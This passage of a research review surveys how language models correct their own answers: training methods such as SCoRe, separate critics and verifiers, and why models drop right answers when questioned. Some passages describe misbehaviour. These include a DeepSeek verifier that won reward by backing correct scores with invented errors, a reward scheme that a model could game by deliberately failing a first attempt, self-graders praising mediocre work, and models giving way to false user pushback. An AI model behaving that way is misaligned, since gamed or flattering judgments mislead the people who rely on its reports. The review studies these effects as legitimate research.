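A model trained only on repairs kept changing right answers. With the extra examples, one version stopped repairing wrong answers as well as changing right ones. It had learned to repeat its first answer, often without any edits. Ordinary reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for right answers instead of giving it examples to copy, tended towards the same behaviour. On the training problems, a model can earn full reward either by correcting its mistakes or by getting the first answer right and repeating it. The reward doesn't favour correcting mistakes, although only that strategy helps on new problems. Fine-tuning had a second weakness. The examples contained the original model's mistakes, and as training changed the model, it got worse at repairing its own new mistakes.

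SCoRe uses two stages of reinforcement learning. In the first, only the second attempt earns a reward, and a penalty keeps the first attempt close to what the original model would have written. The model can't score by improving its first answer, so it has to learn to make useful changes. In the second stage, both attempts earn a reward, with a bonus for progress. If r₁ and r₂ are 1 for a right attempt and 0 for a wrong one, the second attempt earns

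r₂ + α(r₂ − r₁)

where α here is a constant, ideally above 1. With α = 2, a repair earns 3 over the two attempts, two right answers earn 2, two wrong answers earn 0, and a flip costs 1. On paper, a model could earn the most by deliberately failing first, but on MATH its first attempts improved by 7.4 points. Without the first stage, the gain between attempts shrank from 4.4 points to 2.2, and without the bonus it shrank to 2.6.

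Kumar and colleagues report that their training method, SCoRe, turned a loss of 11.2 points from self-correction into a gain of 4.4. Of that 15.6-point improvement, 14.4 points came from changing fewer right answers to wrong ones and 1.2 from fixing more wrong answers. SCoRe mainly taught the model to leave right answers alone, but the increase in fixes shows that the model didn't just become more reluctant to revise. The low starting point also makes the method look better. The second prompt said that there might be an error in the solution, and with a Self-Refine prompt the untrained model lost only one point, so the gain of 4.4 points is the safer figure. In programming, a model trained on one set of problems gained 12.2 points between attempts on another set, HumanEval, compared with 3.0 before training.

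This kind of training needs correct answers, but the trained model works without them. *Reinforcing Step-level Reasoning for Effective Self-Correction in LLMs* (2026) describes several later methods, including some that train a model to catch individual wrong steps, and again found reinforcement learning more robust than fine-tuning alone. However, *Teaching Large Reasoning Models Effective Reflection* (2026) warns that a model trained to reflect sometimes tries to correct valid steps.

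The skill may also be narrow. *Benchmarks Don't Talk Back* (Abbasloo and Cheng, 2026) applied SCoRe to two open models, Qwen3-8B and Gemma-2 9B, and then had other models argue against the trained models' answers. The trained models answered better but gave up right answers about as often as before. Abbasloo and Cheng then trained the models on objections the models raised themselves. A model answered, argued against its answer in a separate context, judged that argument and answered again. The reward penalised giving up a right answer and rejecting a valid objection equally. Across 11 outside challengers, this training cut the share of right answers given up by 25 percentage points for Qwen and 36 for Gemma.

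### Correction inside a single reasoning trace

Reasoning models write out a long train of thought before they answer, and they often check it along the way without a second prompt. *Language Models can perform Single-Utterance Self-Correction of Perturbed Reasoning* (Silver, Sun and colleagues, 2025) tested whether such checks catch errors. The researchers let seven models begin a solution, inserted a mistake and had the models continue as if they had written it themselves. In one problem, the inserted text gave a worker's overtime rate as 1.5 times her normal rate. Llama 3.3 70B corrected this to 1.2, the figure in the question, and recalculated.

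The reasoning model DeepSeek-R1 solved 96% of grade-school problems normally and 89% after a planted error. QwQ, a smaller reasoning model, fell from 95% to 66%. Two large models without special reasoning training still solved more than 40%, but three small ones solved only 9% to 12%. Silver and colleagues caution that planted errors may be easier to notice than a model's own.

Later evidence supports that caution. Phan, Nguyen and colleagues (2026), in *Decoding the Critique Mechanism in Large Reasoning Models*, planted false sums such as 3 + 4 = 6. Three smaller versions of R1 rarely corrected the sum openly, but on 55% to 78% of grade-school problems, their reasoning ended on a wrong result and their final answer was still right. This silent recovery was much rarer with errors that arose naturally. The smallest R1 model reached a wrong result in its reasoning on 17.5% of the problems and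 still gave the right answer in about one in nine of those cases, or 1.9% of all problems.

Kang, Deng and colleagues (2025), in *First Try Matters*, examined ordinary reasoning by eight models on five sets of math problems. They marked each point where a model stated an answer and counted everything after the first answer as reflection. More than 90% of reflections confirmed the existing answer, and for most models fewer than 2% corrected a wrong one. Reflection took up 17% to 48% of the tokens and raised accuracy by 1.4 to 3.5 percentage points.

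Those gains are small, but the models made them without any outside information. The gains also exclude mistakes that a model fixed before stating its first answer. When Kang and colleagues used a small detector to stop Qwen3-8B at its first answer, accuracy fell from 84.7% to 80.9%. Unless the detector often stopped the model too soon, reflection after the first answer had been reducing errors by about a fifth.

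Training on examples with more reflection helped mainly by improving models' first answers, rather than their ability to correct those answers. Models that learned from solutions with six stated answers instead of one gained about four points, but only 0.3 points of that came from better reflection. Reinforcement learning had a similar effect on two other models. Their first answers improved by 4.6 and 7.7 points, while the contribution of reflection grew by only 0.3 and 0.1 points.

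Jiang, Dong and colleagues (2026) were more pessimistic in *FoE*. They tested Qwen3-8B on AIME 2025, a set of 30 competition problems, and excluded cases where its first and later solutions were both right. In 15.5% of the remaining cases, a right first solution was followed by a wrong one, while the reverse happened in 5.4%. But when Kang and colleagues stopped the same model at its first answer on the same contest, its score fell by 5.8 points. These results can both be true if later solutions are often wrong but the model still settles on the right answer. Kang and colleagues' measurement is more relevant because users see the final answer.

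Reflection may help less outside mathematics. In *Illusions of reflection* (2025), models did better on an open-ended task after reflecting, but when they failed again, they repeated the same kind of failure 85% of the time. Reasoning models gained no more from reflection than the other models did.

### Whether another attempt would do as well

A second pass uses extra computation, and the model might have gained as much by starting again. Gu, De and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Performance Gap Between Parallel and Sequential Sampling in Large Reasoning Models*, had models solve contest problems in mathematics and programming, either several times independently or in a chain where the model saw its earlier attempts before each new one. Independent attempts did better when the number of solutions was the same. Within the chain, the prompt "Please re-answer" worked better in mathematics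 than asking the model to find problems in its earlier attempts, and about as well in programming.

The main reason seems to be that a model explores less when its prompt includes an earlier solution. It thinks for less time and sometimes copies the solution word for word. Prompt length was not the cause, since adding 32,000 tokens of unrelated code did no harm. Because the model thought for less time, the chain also used fewer tokens per solution, so the comparison wasn't matched for compute. *The Sequential Edge* (2025) reports the opposite result at matched compute, using a vote that gives more weight to confident answers.

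Models trained specifically to correct themselves can gain more from correction than from voting among independent answers. With a budget of 32 solutions per problem, Kumar and colleagues gained 7.4 points by voting and 10.5 by using half the budget for corrections. In *PAG* (2025), which trains a model to verify its own work, eight answers with one correction each beat a vote among four times as many generations.

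Stav and colleagues did not compare self-review with repeated sampling, but their counts allow a rough comparison. Suppose the second answer were a fresh attempt, independent of the first and equally likely to be right. Claude Haiku 4.5 started at 75.6% on SAT, so fresh attempts would have changed about 18% of the items from right to wrong. The review changed none, which means the model could recognise its right answers. Voting among repeated samples would also be awkward here, because a SAT problem can have many valid solutions and right answers need not agree. On HLE, where the same model started at 11%, fresh attempts would have corrected 9.8% of the items and changed 9.8% from right to wrong. The review corrected 11.0% and changed 8.5% from right to wrong, so it achieved little more on those questions than a second try would have.

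## The case for a separate critic, and four explanations of why it might help

People who use a separate agent as the critic mainly cite how well their finished systems perform. But those systems usually differ from a plain model in several other ways too.

### What the builders say

In 2026 an engineer at Anthropic described building web applications with one agent that writes the program and another that evaluates it. Agents that graded their own work praised it confidently even when it was obviously mediocre. A separate evaluator also tended to be generous, since it too was a language model, but the engineer found making it sceptical "far more tractable than making a generator critical of its own work".

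*QED* (2026), an open-source system that writes mathematical proofs, gives a different reason. The reasoning became circular when the prover and the verifier shared a context, so the developers split them into separate agents. In one experiment, with GPT-5.5 in both roles, the verifier accepted 17 of 214 candidate proofs, none of which was wrong. That result doesn't show how many of the 197 rejected proofs were correct.

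Separate critics are now common enough to appear in catalogues of agent designs. *A Two-Dimensional Framework for AI Agent Design Patterns* (Huang and Zhou, 2026) calls the design "generator-critic" and justifies it with Huang and colleagues' finding that models cannot reliably correct themselves without external feedback. It lists three versions, which use different prompts, a different model, or tools such as a test suite. That finding is an odd reason to use different prompts, because Huang and colleagues' loop already used them. According to ZenML's *Multi-Agent Systems in Production* (2026), Cognition, which makes the coding agent Devin, at first advised against systems with several agents but now pairs a coding agent with a reviewing one.

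### Aletheia

Google DeepMind's Aletheia, announced in February 2026, is a research agent for mathematics. It writes proofs in ordinary language, so it can't rely on proof-checking software to confirm them. Feng, Trinh and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Autonomous Mathematics Research*, describe three parts, each of which makes its own calls to a Gemini model. The generator writes a candidate solution and the verifier looks for flaws. A flowchart in Luong and Mirrokni (2026), *Accelerating Mathematical and Scientific Discovery with Gemini Deep Think*, shows what happens next:

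- If the verifier finds the solution correct, Aletheia returns it to the user.
- If the solution needs minor fixes, a reviser rewrites it and the verifier checks the new version.
- If the solution has a critical flaw, the generator starts again.

The cycle ends when the verifier approves a solution or the attempts reach a preset limit. In the second case Aletheia returns no solution.

Feng and colleagues say they chose this design after noticing that a reasoning model can recognise flaws it had overlooked when its final output is separated from its intermediate thinking and it is prompted well. They suggest that the model may overlook these flaws because training rewards guessing or bluffing, or because its long train of thought lends misleading support to a wrong solution. They did not test either idea, but they report that doing the verification separately works in practice.

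Human graders gave Aletheia 95.1% on 30 olympiad-style problems, and 98.3% on the 29 for which it returned a solution. DeepMind's July 2025 system had scored 65.7%, but much of the improvement came from a better base model. Deep Think, a Gemini mode that explores several ideas in parallel, reached about 90% with the same base model as Aletheia. Aletheia returned solutions to fewer than 60% of a set of doctoral-level exercises, and more than 82% of those solutions were right.

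Aletheia is designed to decline to answer some problems. InfoQ's *Google’s Aletheia Advances the State of the Art of Fully Autonomous Agentic Math Research* describes its attempt at FirstProof, a set of ten unpublished research problems. Experts judged six of its solutions publishable after minor revisions, and it gave no solutions to the other four. DeepMind's researchers suspect that many mathematicians would give up some problem-solving ability for greater accuracy.

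Aletheia was much less reliable on open problems. In December 2025, Feng and colleagues ran it, with a weaker base model, on 700 problems posed by the mathematician Paul Erdős that an online database listed as unsolved. It returned 212 candidate solutions. Mathematicians could grade 200 of them, and 137 (68.5%) were fundamentally flawed. Another 50 were technically valid but answered a reading of the question that Erdős did not intend, often a trivial one. Only 13 correctly answered the intended question, and nine of those problems had already been solved in the literature.

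When correct proofs are rare, most of the proofs that a fairly good verifier approves can still be wrong. Suppose 5% of candidates are correct, and the verifier accepts all the correct ones and rejects 90% of the wrong ones. Out of 100 candidates, it approves on average 5 correct proofs and 9.5 wrong ones, so only 34% of the approved proofs are correct. Retrying makes this worse. If the generator writes five wrong proofs of something it cannot prove, the chance that the verifier approves at least one is 1 − 0.9⁵, or 41%, assuming its misses are independent. A loop that runs until the verifier approves will therefore sometimes stop at a wrong proof that the verifier missed.

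Feng and colleagues ran Deep Think, with the same base model, on the 13 Erdős problems that Aletheia had solved. Deep Think solved eight of them using about twice the compute. It also reproduced Aletheia's contribution to three of five research papers using a similar total amount of compute. Feng and colleagues call these tests ablation studies, though they ran a different system rather than removing one component of Aletheia to measure what it contributed.

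These comparisons make it less likely that compute alone explains Aletheia's results, but they do not isolate the effect of the separate verifier, because Aletheia also has a reviser, uses its own internal prompts and relies heavily on web search. The choice of problems also favours Aletheia, since the set of 13 includes only problems it had solved.

A 2025 pipeline by Yichen Huang and Lin Yang, a simpler forerunner of Aletheia, uses one model throughout. According to *Towards Robust Mathematical Reasoning* (2025), a solution has to pass five checks, any failed check sends it back for repair, and ten failures in a row end the run. *Automated Conjecture Resolution with Formal Verification* (2026) reports that Gemini 2.5 Pro, Grok 4 and GPT-5 solved five of the six problems from the 2025 International Mathematical Olympiad (IMO) with this procedure, far more than without it. Samanta and colleagues'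 experiment with nine checks suggests that repeated checking mostly moves the threshold.

### DeepSeekMath-V2 and the critic's critic

A critic can also report errors that don't exist. Shao, Luo and colleagues (2025) at DeepSeek met this problem when they trained a proof verifier, as they describe in *DeepSeekMath-V2*. The verifier lists the problems in a proof and scores it 1 if it is complete and rigorous, 0.5 if it has minor errors or omissions, and 0 if it has a fatal flaw. At first the verifier's reward depended mainly on how close its score came to a human expert's, so it could earn the full reward by giving a flawed proof the right score, even if it justified that score with an invented error.

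Shao and colleagues therefore trained a second verifier, which they call a meta-verifier, on experts' grades of the first verifier's criticisms. It uses the problem, the proof and the criticism to rate whether the reported errors exist and justify the score. They multiplied the first verifier's reward by this rating, so that a correct score backed by an invented error no longer received a high reward. The average quality of the criticisms rose from 0.85 to 0.96, and the scores were as accurate as before.

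The meta-verifier supplied both the training reward and the quality figures, so the figures may exaggerate the improvement. The verifier had become better at explaining its verdicts, which helps a reviser that has to act on them, but its scores were no more accurate, so it was no better at telling sound proofs from flawed ones. OSVerify, a proof checker described in *Notes on Generative AI for Mathematical Research* (2026), divides the work similarly: one agent proposes errors and another validates them.

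Shao and colleagues also saw the leniency that Anthropic's engineer describes. When their generator wrote a proof and assessed it in the same response, it tended to call the proof correct even when the verifier easily found flaws. But the verifier had special training in finding flaws, so the contrast doesn't show what separation contributes. They then trained the generator to assess itself. Apart from a check on the format, each response earned

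0.76·R_Y + 0.24·R_Z

where R_Y is the verifier's score for the proof. R_Z is high when the self-assessment agrees with that score and the meta-verifier finds its criticisms sound. A hopeless proof with an accurate self-assessment earns 0.24, and the same proof with a claim of full correctness earns nothing.

In the final system, one model both writes and checks the proofs. For each contest problem, it starts with 64 proofs and checks each one 64 times. It then rewrites the best proofs using the criticisms, stopping when one proof passes all 64 checks or after 16 rounds. It solved five of the six problems from IMO 2025 and scored 118 out of 120 on the 2024 Putnam, an undergraduate contest where the best human score was 90.

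DeepSeek used a separate critic to train a model that could then critique its own work. After such training, at least, a different model seems unnecessary at the time of use. Shao and colleagues did not test whether the checks need separate calls. In a simpler procedure, the model assessed each proof in the same response and then tried again, and its proofs also improved over up to eight attempts.

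### Opera

In programming, a critic often has to judge unfinished work, where a sensible intermediate step can look like a mistake. In *Opera*, Mei, Hu and colleagues (2026) built a critic that reads a coding agent's transcript and sometimes inserts a note into the agent's conversation. It reviews the agent's work every few turns, and also when the agent repeats itself, runs into errors or reports that it has finished.

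At each review, the critic either lets the agent continue or writes a note about one problem. The note includes the evidence, a proposed correction and a criterion for when the problem counts as solved. Simple filters remove repeated suggestions, among other things. A separate call to the critic's model then audits the note and accepts or rejects it without rewriting it. An accepted note stays in the agent's context until another audit finds that the agent has met the criterion.

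In one task, an agent searched a code base eight times with an option its search tool did not support. It had also hidden the tool's error messages, so every search seemed to find nothing. The critic pointed this out and suggested another command, which found the right file at once. The agent then completed the task, which it had failed in all three runs without the critic.

The table shows the share of tasks that the open model Qwen3.8-27B completed on three programming benchmarks, with GPT-5.6 Sol as the critic.

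| Benchmark | No critic | Critic without audits | Critic with audits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Terminal-Bench 2.1 | 65.9% | 68.5% | 73.8% |
| SWE-Bench Pro (100 tasks) | 75.3% | 78.3% | 79.3% |
| DeepSWE | 32.4% | 36.9% | 41.3% |

Without the audits, the critic lost about two thirds of its benefit on Terminal-Bench and half on DeepSWE. The one-point difference on SWE-Bench Pro is smaller than the variation between runs. Even with the audits, feedback did some harm. Stronger agents completed more tasks they had never managed alone, but also failed more often on tasks they had always completed.

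Mei and colleagues then replaced GPT with other critics, including the agent's own model in a separate call. On DeepSWE, this self-critique raised the scores of Qwen3.8-27B and DeepSeek-V4-Flash by 6.2 points each, at least as much as critiques from Claude did. Qwen3.8-27B gained 8.9 points with GPT as its critic. Weak agents were poor critics of themselves. On the two benchmarks where it could solve any tasks, the small Qwen3.5-9B gained at most 2.7 points from self-critique and at least 12.4 from GPT's critiques.

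The filters let through only about a third of the self-critic's proposed notes, mainly because it kept raising new problems while an earlier note was still open. Mei and colleagues infer that much of the benefit of self-critique comes from the framework, since the self-critic has no information that the agent lacks. They also point out that self-critique used extra compute, which they did not control for. They did not test having the agent review its work inside its own conversation, so the result can't show what the separate call added.

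### Splitting builder and evaluator

The system at Anthropic has a planner, a generator and an evaluator. The planner expands a short request into a full specification. Before writing each part of the program, the generator agrees with the evaluator on the criteria for considering it finished. One agreement had 27 criteria. The evaluator then clicks through the running program as a user would, and rejects the work if any grade falls below a fixed threshold.

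Separating the evaluator did not make it strict. In early runs it found real faults, reasoned that they weren't serious and approved the work. The engineer spent several rounds reading its logs, looking for verdicts that seemed wrong and rewriting its instructions.

The engineer compared this system with a single agent on a one-sentence request for a program that makes video games. The single agent produced a game that didn't respond to the controls, while the full system produced one that worked. But the full system cost more than 20 times as much and also had a planner, and clicking through a running program provides external feedback. In related work on website design, the first drafts were better than an unprompted model's before the evaluator had commented. The engineer had given the grading criteria to both the generator and the evaluator, so part of the gain came from better instructions,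 as it did in *Self-Refine*.

With a newer model, Claude Opus 4.6, the evaluator became "unnecessary overhead" on tasks the generator already handled well, but it still helped on harder ones, as the accounting identity predicts.

None of these teams published an ablation that isolates the effect of separation. Such an ablation would keep the model, instructions, tools and budget the same and move only the criticism out of the generator's conversation. Mei and colleagues came closest by removing the audits and varying the critic's model. Anthropic's engineer removed parts of the system one at a time, but kept the evaluator and judged the effect informally.

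### Four explanations

If a separate critic does help, one possible reason is the authorship label. A model may judge an answer more leniently when the transcript marks it as the model's own. If that is the reason, relabelling the answer as the user's should help as much as using a separate critic.

Another possible explanation is that the conversation misleads the critic, because it contains the reasoning that produced the answer, which may make an error look justified. This is one of Feng and colleagues' two guesses, and it fits the circular reasoning that *QED* describes. *VeriHarness* (2026) adds that a critic with a finished answer and a separate context can focus on testing particular claims. If this explanation is right, the same model should do better in a new session, while a new label in the old conversation should help little.

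A fresh session won't help if the critic lacks the knowledge that the generator lacked. Mei and colleagues suspect that weak agents made poor self-critics because they had the same blind spots when critiquing as when answering. A verifier that misreads one of Erdős's questions in the same way as the generator will approve the trivial answer. If a critic helps because it is independent of the generator, only a different model should help. A fair test needs two models that are about equally capable, because a stronger critic may help just by being stronger. Either independence or greater capability could explain GPT's advantage over self-critique in *Opera*.

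Finally, the gain may come from the extra compute alone. If so, self-consistency, which samples several answers and picks the most common one, should do as well with the same amount of compute. Proofs and programs, though, need some way other than voting to choose among the samples.

| Explanation | What would have to matter | Prediction |
|---|---|---|
| Authorship label | Whether the transcript marks the answer as the model's own | Relabelling the answer in the same context is enough |
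| Fresh context | Whether the critic sees the conversation that produced the answer | The same model in a new session is enough, but relabelling is not |
| Different model | Whether the critic shares the generator's blind spots | Only a different model helps |
| Added compute | How many tokens or calls the system uses | Sampling and voting at equal cost does as well |

More than one explanation may be true. A new session usually changes the label too, and a different model usually changes both the session and the label. To separate the effects, an experimenter has to compare a new session with relabelling alone, and a different model with a new session of the same model, instead of comparing each with ordinary self-correction.

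A fair comparison also needs to give the generator and the separate critic the same instructions and tools. *VeriHarness* attributes part of its verifier's advantage to human-written checklists and to looking up sources for specific claims, and a developer could give a generator both.

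## Why a model gives up a right answer

Whether a separate critic can help depends on why a model's review of its own answer goes wrong. The model may take the request to check as a sign that its answer is wrong. Making a model more willing to fix its errors may also make it more willing to drop right answers. Or the model may detect a problem but be unable to produce a better answer. The evidence for the first two explanations is good, and they are closely related. The third mostly explains why wrong answers stay wrong.

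### The request to check as a hint

In *Understanding the Dark Side of LLMs' Intrinsic Self-Correction*, Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2025) asked nine models the 3,270 yes-or-no questions in BoolQ. They followed every answer, right or wrong, with "Are you sure? Think and answer again." All nine models lost accuracy. The last column of the table can be calculated from the other figures if every answer was readable.

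| Model | Accuracy before | Accuracy after | Right answers flipped | Wrong answers repaired |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1 | 79.7% | 78.1% | 7.9% | 23% |
| GPT-4o | 84.1% | 79.2% | 11.3% | 29% |
| o1-preview | 83.6% | 78.7% | 13.2% | 37% |
| o1-mini | 78.3% | 74.1% | 15.6% | 37% |
| Llama-2-7B | 61.5% | 52.8% | 26.5% | 20% |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 78.2% | 69.0% | 28.5% | 60% |
| GPT-3.5 | 74.6% | 62.5% | 34.0% | 52% |
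| Llama-3-8B | 70.4% | 50.1% | 58.2% | 70% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 69.6% | 49.2% | 58.8% | 68% |

Except for Llama-2, the models that changed many right answers also corrected many wrong ones. R1 looks much steadier than V3 because it changed fewer answers, both right and wrong. It was no better at choosing which to change, with a sensitivity (d′) of about 0.7, compared with about 0.8 for V3.

The two newer Llama models did worse than if they had ignored their first answers. Llama-3-8B gets about 30% of the questions wrong, so answering again independently would turn about 30% of its right answers wrong. After the follow-up, it turned 58% of them wrong, so the follow-up pushed it away from its first answer. When Zhang and colleagues repeated the request for ten rounds, GPT-3.5 changed 81.3% of its answers more than six times.

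To see where the change happens, they looked inside the Llama models. A language model passes text through a stack of layers, 32 of them in Llama-3-8B, and only the last one produces the next word. A tuned lens is a small trained translation that turns the internal state of an earlier layer into a prediction, as if the model had stopped there. For layer ℓ with internal state h, the scores for all possible next words are

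W · LayerNorm(A·h + b)

where A and b are the translation learned for that layer, LayerNorm rescales the result, and W is the model's own final step from internal state to words. Subtracting the probability of the wrong answer from that of the right one shows which way the model leans at each depth.

In one example, Llama-3-8B favoured the right answer more strongly with each deeper layer when it first responded. After "Are you sure?", its preference wavered and ended on the wrong answer. On average, Llama's intermediate answer changed 14.1% of the time during self-correction, compared with 8.3% during the first response. The researchers also tried the follow-up "You are wrong", which produced curves very close to those for "Are you sure?", with a Jensen-Shannon divergence (a distance that is zero for identical distributions) of 0.0186. They conclude that asking a model to reconsider may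 work much like telling it that it's wrong. A follow-up that praised the answer would have been a useful comparison, because any two follow-ups may produce similar curves in the early layers.

Outsiders can't inspect the internal layers of closed models such as GPT-4o, so Zhang and colleagues used a second method on them. They removed a word or passage from the conversation and measured how much the log probability of the final answer changed. When a model had given up a right answer, the follow-up prompt most often had the greatest influence. When the model had kept a right answer, the words of the original question had more influence, and its own first answer never had the greatest.

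Part of this finding is close to inevitable, because the model would not have answered again without the follow-up, so the follow-up has to account for much of any change. Altering the conversation is a better test. Zhang, Qiu and colleagues (2024) tried two remedies in the first version of the paper. One repeats the original question at the end of the follow-up, so that the model reads it last. The other fine-tunes the model on conversations in which it had flipped, ten for the GPT models and four for Llama, with the second answer replaced by the right one. The repair rates in this table are again calculated from the accuracy figures.

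| Model | Remedy | Right answers flipped | Wrong answers repaired |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | None | 11.3% | 29% |
| GPT-4o | Question repeated | 6.0% | 29% |
| GPT-4o | Fine-tuned | 0% | 25% |
| GPT-3.5 | None | 34.0% | 52% |
| GPT-3.5 | Question repeated | 23.1% | 39% |
| GPT-3.5 | Fine-tuned | 0% | 6% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | None | 58.8% | 68% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | Question repeated | 52.8% | 64% |
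| Llama-3.1-8B | Fine-tuned | 0% | 2% |

Repeating the question nearly halved how often GPT-4o abandoned correct answers, without reducing how often it corrected wrong ones. For GPT-3.5, it reduced both. After fine-tuning, none of the three models abandoned correct answers, and all were more accurate on the second pass than on the first. But only GPT-4o still corrected a fair share of its errors. GPT-3.5 and Llama had almost stopped changing their answers, as some of Kumar and colleagues' models did after training on examples.

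Ten conversations about simple facts changed how GPT-4o responds to being asked again, and the effect carried over to other tasks. Its flip rate fell from 21.9% to 7.0% on HumanEval's programming problems and from 17.9% to 6.0% on HotpotQA. The conversations can't have taught GPT-4o much about the world, so this is the paper's best evidence that many flips are a learned reaction to the request rather than a sign of missing knowledge.

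The flip rates were highest in ALFWorld, a text simulation of household chores, where GPT-4o failed on 76.6% of the tasks it had first completed and o1-mini failed on 92.3% (12 of 13). Zhang and colleagues read the transcripts and described the failures using three terms from psychology. In "overthinking", the model planned at length and took few useful actions. o1-mini averaged 15.4 planning steps in these failures, compared with 5.3 in normal runs. In "cognitive overload", the prompt had grown long with feedback and the record of the earlier attempt, and the model got the syntax of a command wrong. In "perfectionism", a model that had fetched two pillows one after the other tried to pick up both at once, which the simulator doesn't allow.

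These terms describe the failures without explaining them. A model may plan more because a run is already going badly. Household tasks also require a sequence of correct actions on the second attempt, while BoolQ requires one word, so some of the flips on household tasks are probably ordinary unreliability.

### Pushback from a user

Chatbots can also give up right answers when users disagree with them. UNESCO and University College London tested up to 33 models in 13 languages for a report on AI and climate science that they presented in November 2026, according to allAfrica's *AI Gets Climate Science Right* (2026). Kitson's *UNESCO study finds AI models abandon climate science when challenged* (2026) reports that the models answered 90% of neutral questions correctly. The researchers then challenged right answers from 15 models, first by simply disagreeing, then by posing as experts and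 finally by citing invented evidence. Every model gave up a sizeable share of its right answers, usually at the first objection.

Illingworth (2026) points out in *I Told ChatGPT I Was a Scientist* that the report gives no results by model for this experiment. Illingworth ran 27 similar conversations with ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini, and only one of the three products gave way. The sample is tiny, but it suggests that current products differ a good deal.

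University of Arizona News' *Generative AI succumbs to conversational misinformed pressure and argument* summarises a second study, which tested seven older models, including GPT-4o and DeepSeek-R1, in long conversations with repeated false statements. All seven were easier to mislead on obscure topics. Some alternated between accepting and rejecting the same false statement, much as GPT-3.5 did over ten rounds of "Are you sure?". But four of the models corrected all their errors when the researchers gave them a second chance, so changing an answer can also be useful.

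Pushback differs from self-critique because the user seems to add information. People sometimes have information that a model lacks, so giving way to them can be reasonable, and they may also propose a specific alternative. In EcoEval, a climate benchmark by Lechtenboerger, Pataranutaporn and Maes, models gave way more often when a simulated user proposed a different number than when the user only denied the answer. A request to review contains neither a claim nor an alternative, so the model has to come up with both the objection and the replacement. "Are you sure?" falls in between because it makes no claim, but it comes from the user and can be read as doubt.

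The climate experiment also used only false objections to right answers. It therefore measured how often models abandoned right answers, but not how often they corrected wrong ones. A model that yields to every objection could get the same score as one that yields only to plausible objections.

### Confidence against critique

If a request to check implies an error, a request that implies the answer is right should protect right answers. It does, but the model also corrects fewer wrong ones. *Confidence v.s. Critique* (Yang, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) describes a model's self-correction with two conditional probabilities. The Confidence Level is the chance that a right first answer stays right (1 − f·b in the accounting identity), and the Critique Score is the chance that a wrong one becomes right (d·r). For multiple-choice questions, Yang and colleagues gave an open model each possible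 first answer, recorded the probabilities of its second answer, and weighted these by how likely each first answer was. For open-ended questions, they sampled ten pairs of answers.

One experiment gave Llama-3-8B three follow-up prompts after its first answer. The first repeated the question. The second, a reassuring prompt, said the answer was probably correct and asked the model to refine it. The third, a critical prompt, read "Are you sure? Please reconsider and answer the question again." Before the follow-up, the model answered 62.3% of BoolQ questions and 71.0% of GSM8K problems correctly. The final accuracies for the reassuring and critical prompts are calculated from the identity.

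| Dataset | Follow-up | Right answers flipped | Wrong answers repaired | Accuracy after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BoolQ | Question again | 14.0% | 29.8% | 64.8% |
| BoolQ | Reassuring | 3.9% | 8.9% | 63.2% |
| BoolQ | Critical | 45.4% | 62.3% | 57.5% |
| GSM8K | Question again | 8.3% | 44.9% | 78.1% |
| GSM8K | Reassuring | 6.5% | 32.9% | 75.9% |
| GSM8K | Critical | 22.3% | 47.9% | 69.1% |

Signal detection theory explains why the two rates move together. A model's sensitivity is its ability to tell its right answers from its wrong ones. At a fixed sensitivity, a model that changes more of its wrong answers has to change more of its right ones. On yes-or-no questions, changing a wrong answer always corrects it, so the shares of right and wrong answers that the model changes are enough to estimate its sensitivity. On BoolQ, the estimates are 0.55, 0.42 and 0.43 for the three follow-ups. The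 wording of the follow-up hardly affected sensitivity but moved the threshold for changing an answer a long way.

The tradeoff was worse on GSM8K. Compared with asking again, the critical prompt raised the share of right answers the model abandoned by 14 percentage points, but raised the share of wrong answers it corrected by only 3. Many of the extra objections didn't help because changing a wrong answer doesn't necessarily make it right.

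Examples in the prompt had the same effect as instructions. Llama changed fewer answers, both from right to wrong and from wrong to right, when more of the four examples showed a model keeping a right answer. With two examples of each kind, it behaved about as it did with none.

Zhang and colleagues found a flip rate of 58.2% for Llama-3-8B on BoolQ, using a slightly different wording of "Are you sure?". The model therefore gives up between 4% and 58% of its right answers on this dataset, depending on the follow-up prompt. We can learn little about a model from a single flip rate unless we also know the prompt. These results are also consistent with the small gains that Liu and colleagues got from neutral wording.

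The trade-off limits what prompts can do, but it doesn't hold for every model. When the question was simply repeated, Qwen2.5-72B flipped only 6.1% of its right answers on BoolQ and repaired 41.5% of its wrong ones, which raised its accuracy from 65.5% to 75.9%. DeepSeek-7B changed 1.2% of its right answers and 1.2% of its wrong ones, so its Confidence Level was a high 98.8% because it left nearly every answer unchanged. Stav and colleagues also found very low flip rates on logic problems, where a model can check each clause, which shows that an easier check can reduce flips without reducing repairs.

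Training can make a model more likely both to keep its right answers and to correct its wrong ones. Yang and colleagues fine-tuned Llama-2-7B on BoolQ. After training only on examples of right answers being kept, the model kept 99.1% of its right answers and corrected 1.0% of its wrong ones. After training only on examples of wrong answers being corrected, it corrected 98.9% of its wrong answers but kept 1.3% of its right ones, because it had learned to reverse whatever it said first. After training on a mixture of the two, it kept 83.7% of its right answers and corrected 57.8% of its wrong ones, and reviewing its answers raised its accuracy from 62.4% to 74.0%. After ordinary fine-tuning on questions and answers, it kept 75.8% and corrected 42.8%, and review barely improved its accuracy. The mixture improved the model's ability to tell right answers from wrong ones, which neither kind of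 example did alone.

### Finding a mistake and fixing it

A reviewer can also correctly reject an answer but replace it with another wrong one. In *LLMs cannot find reasoning errors, but can correct them*, Tyen, Mansoor and colleagues (2023) tested the ability to find mistakes separately from the ability to correct them. They collected 2,186 step-by-step solutions that Google's PaLM 2 had written to five kinds of task, such as sorting words alphabetically and tracking objects as people swap them, and marked the first mistake in each, if there was one. People labelled four of the tasks and agreed almost perfectly. GPT-4, the best model, identified the exact step, or the absence of a mistake, in 52.9% of cases.

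The models were also more likely to find fault with sound solutions when they checked more thoroughly. Tyen and colleagues think this is because each extra call is another chance to flag an error wrongly. For example, a check that wrongly flags 5% of sound steps will wrongly flag 46% of sound twelve-step solutions, assuming the errors are independent.

One experiment tested whether PaLM 2 could correct a mistake when given its true location. The software cut the solution off just before the mistaken step, sampled until the model wrote a different step, and let it continue from there. Depending on the task, this corrected 18% to 44% of wrong answers and made 0% to 11% of right answers wrong. Some right answers were at risk because a solution can contain a mistake and still reach the right answer. Going back to a randomly chosen step corrected only 5% to 22% of wrong answers, so the location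 mattered.

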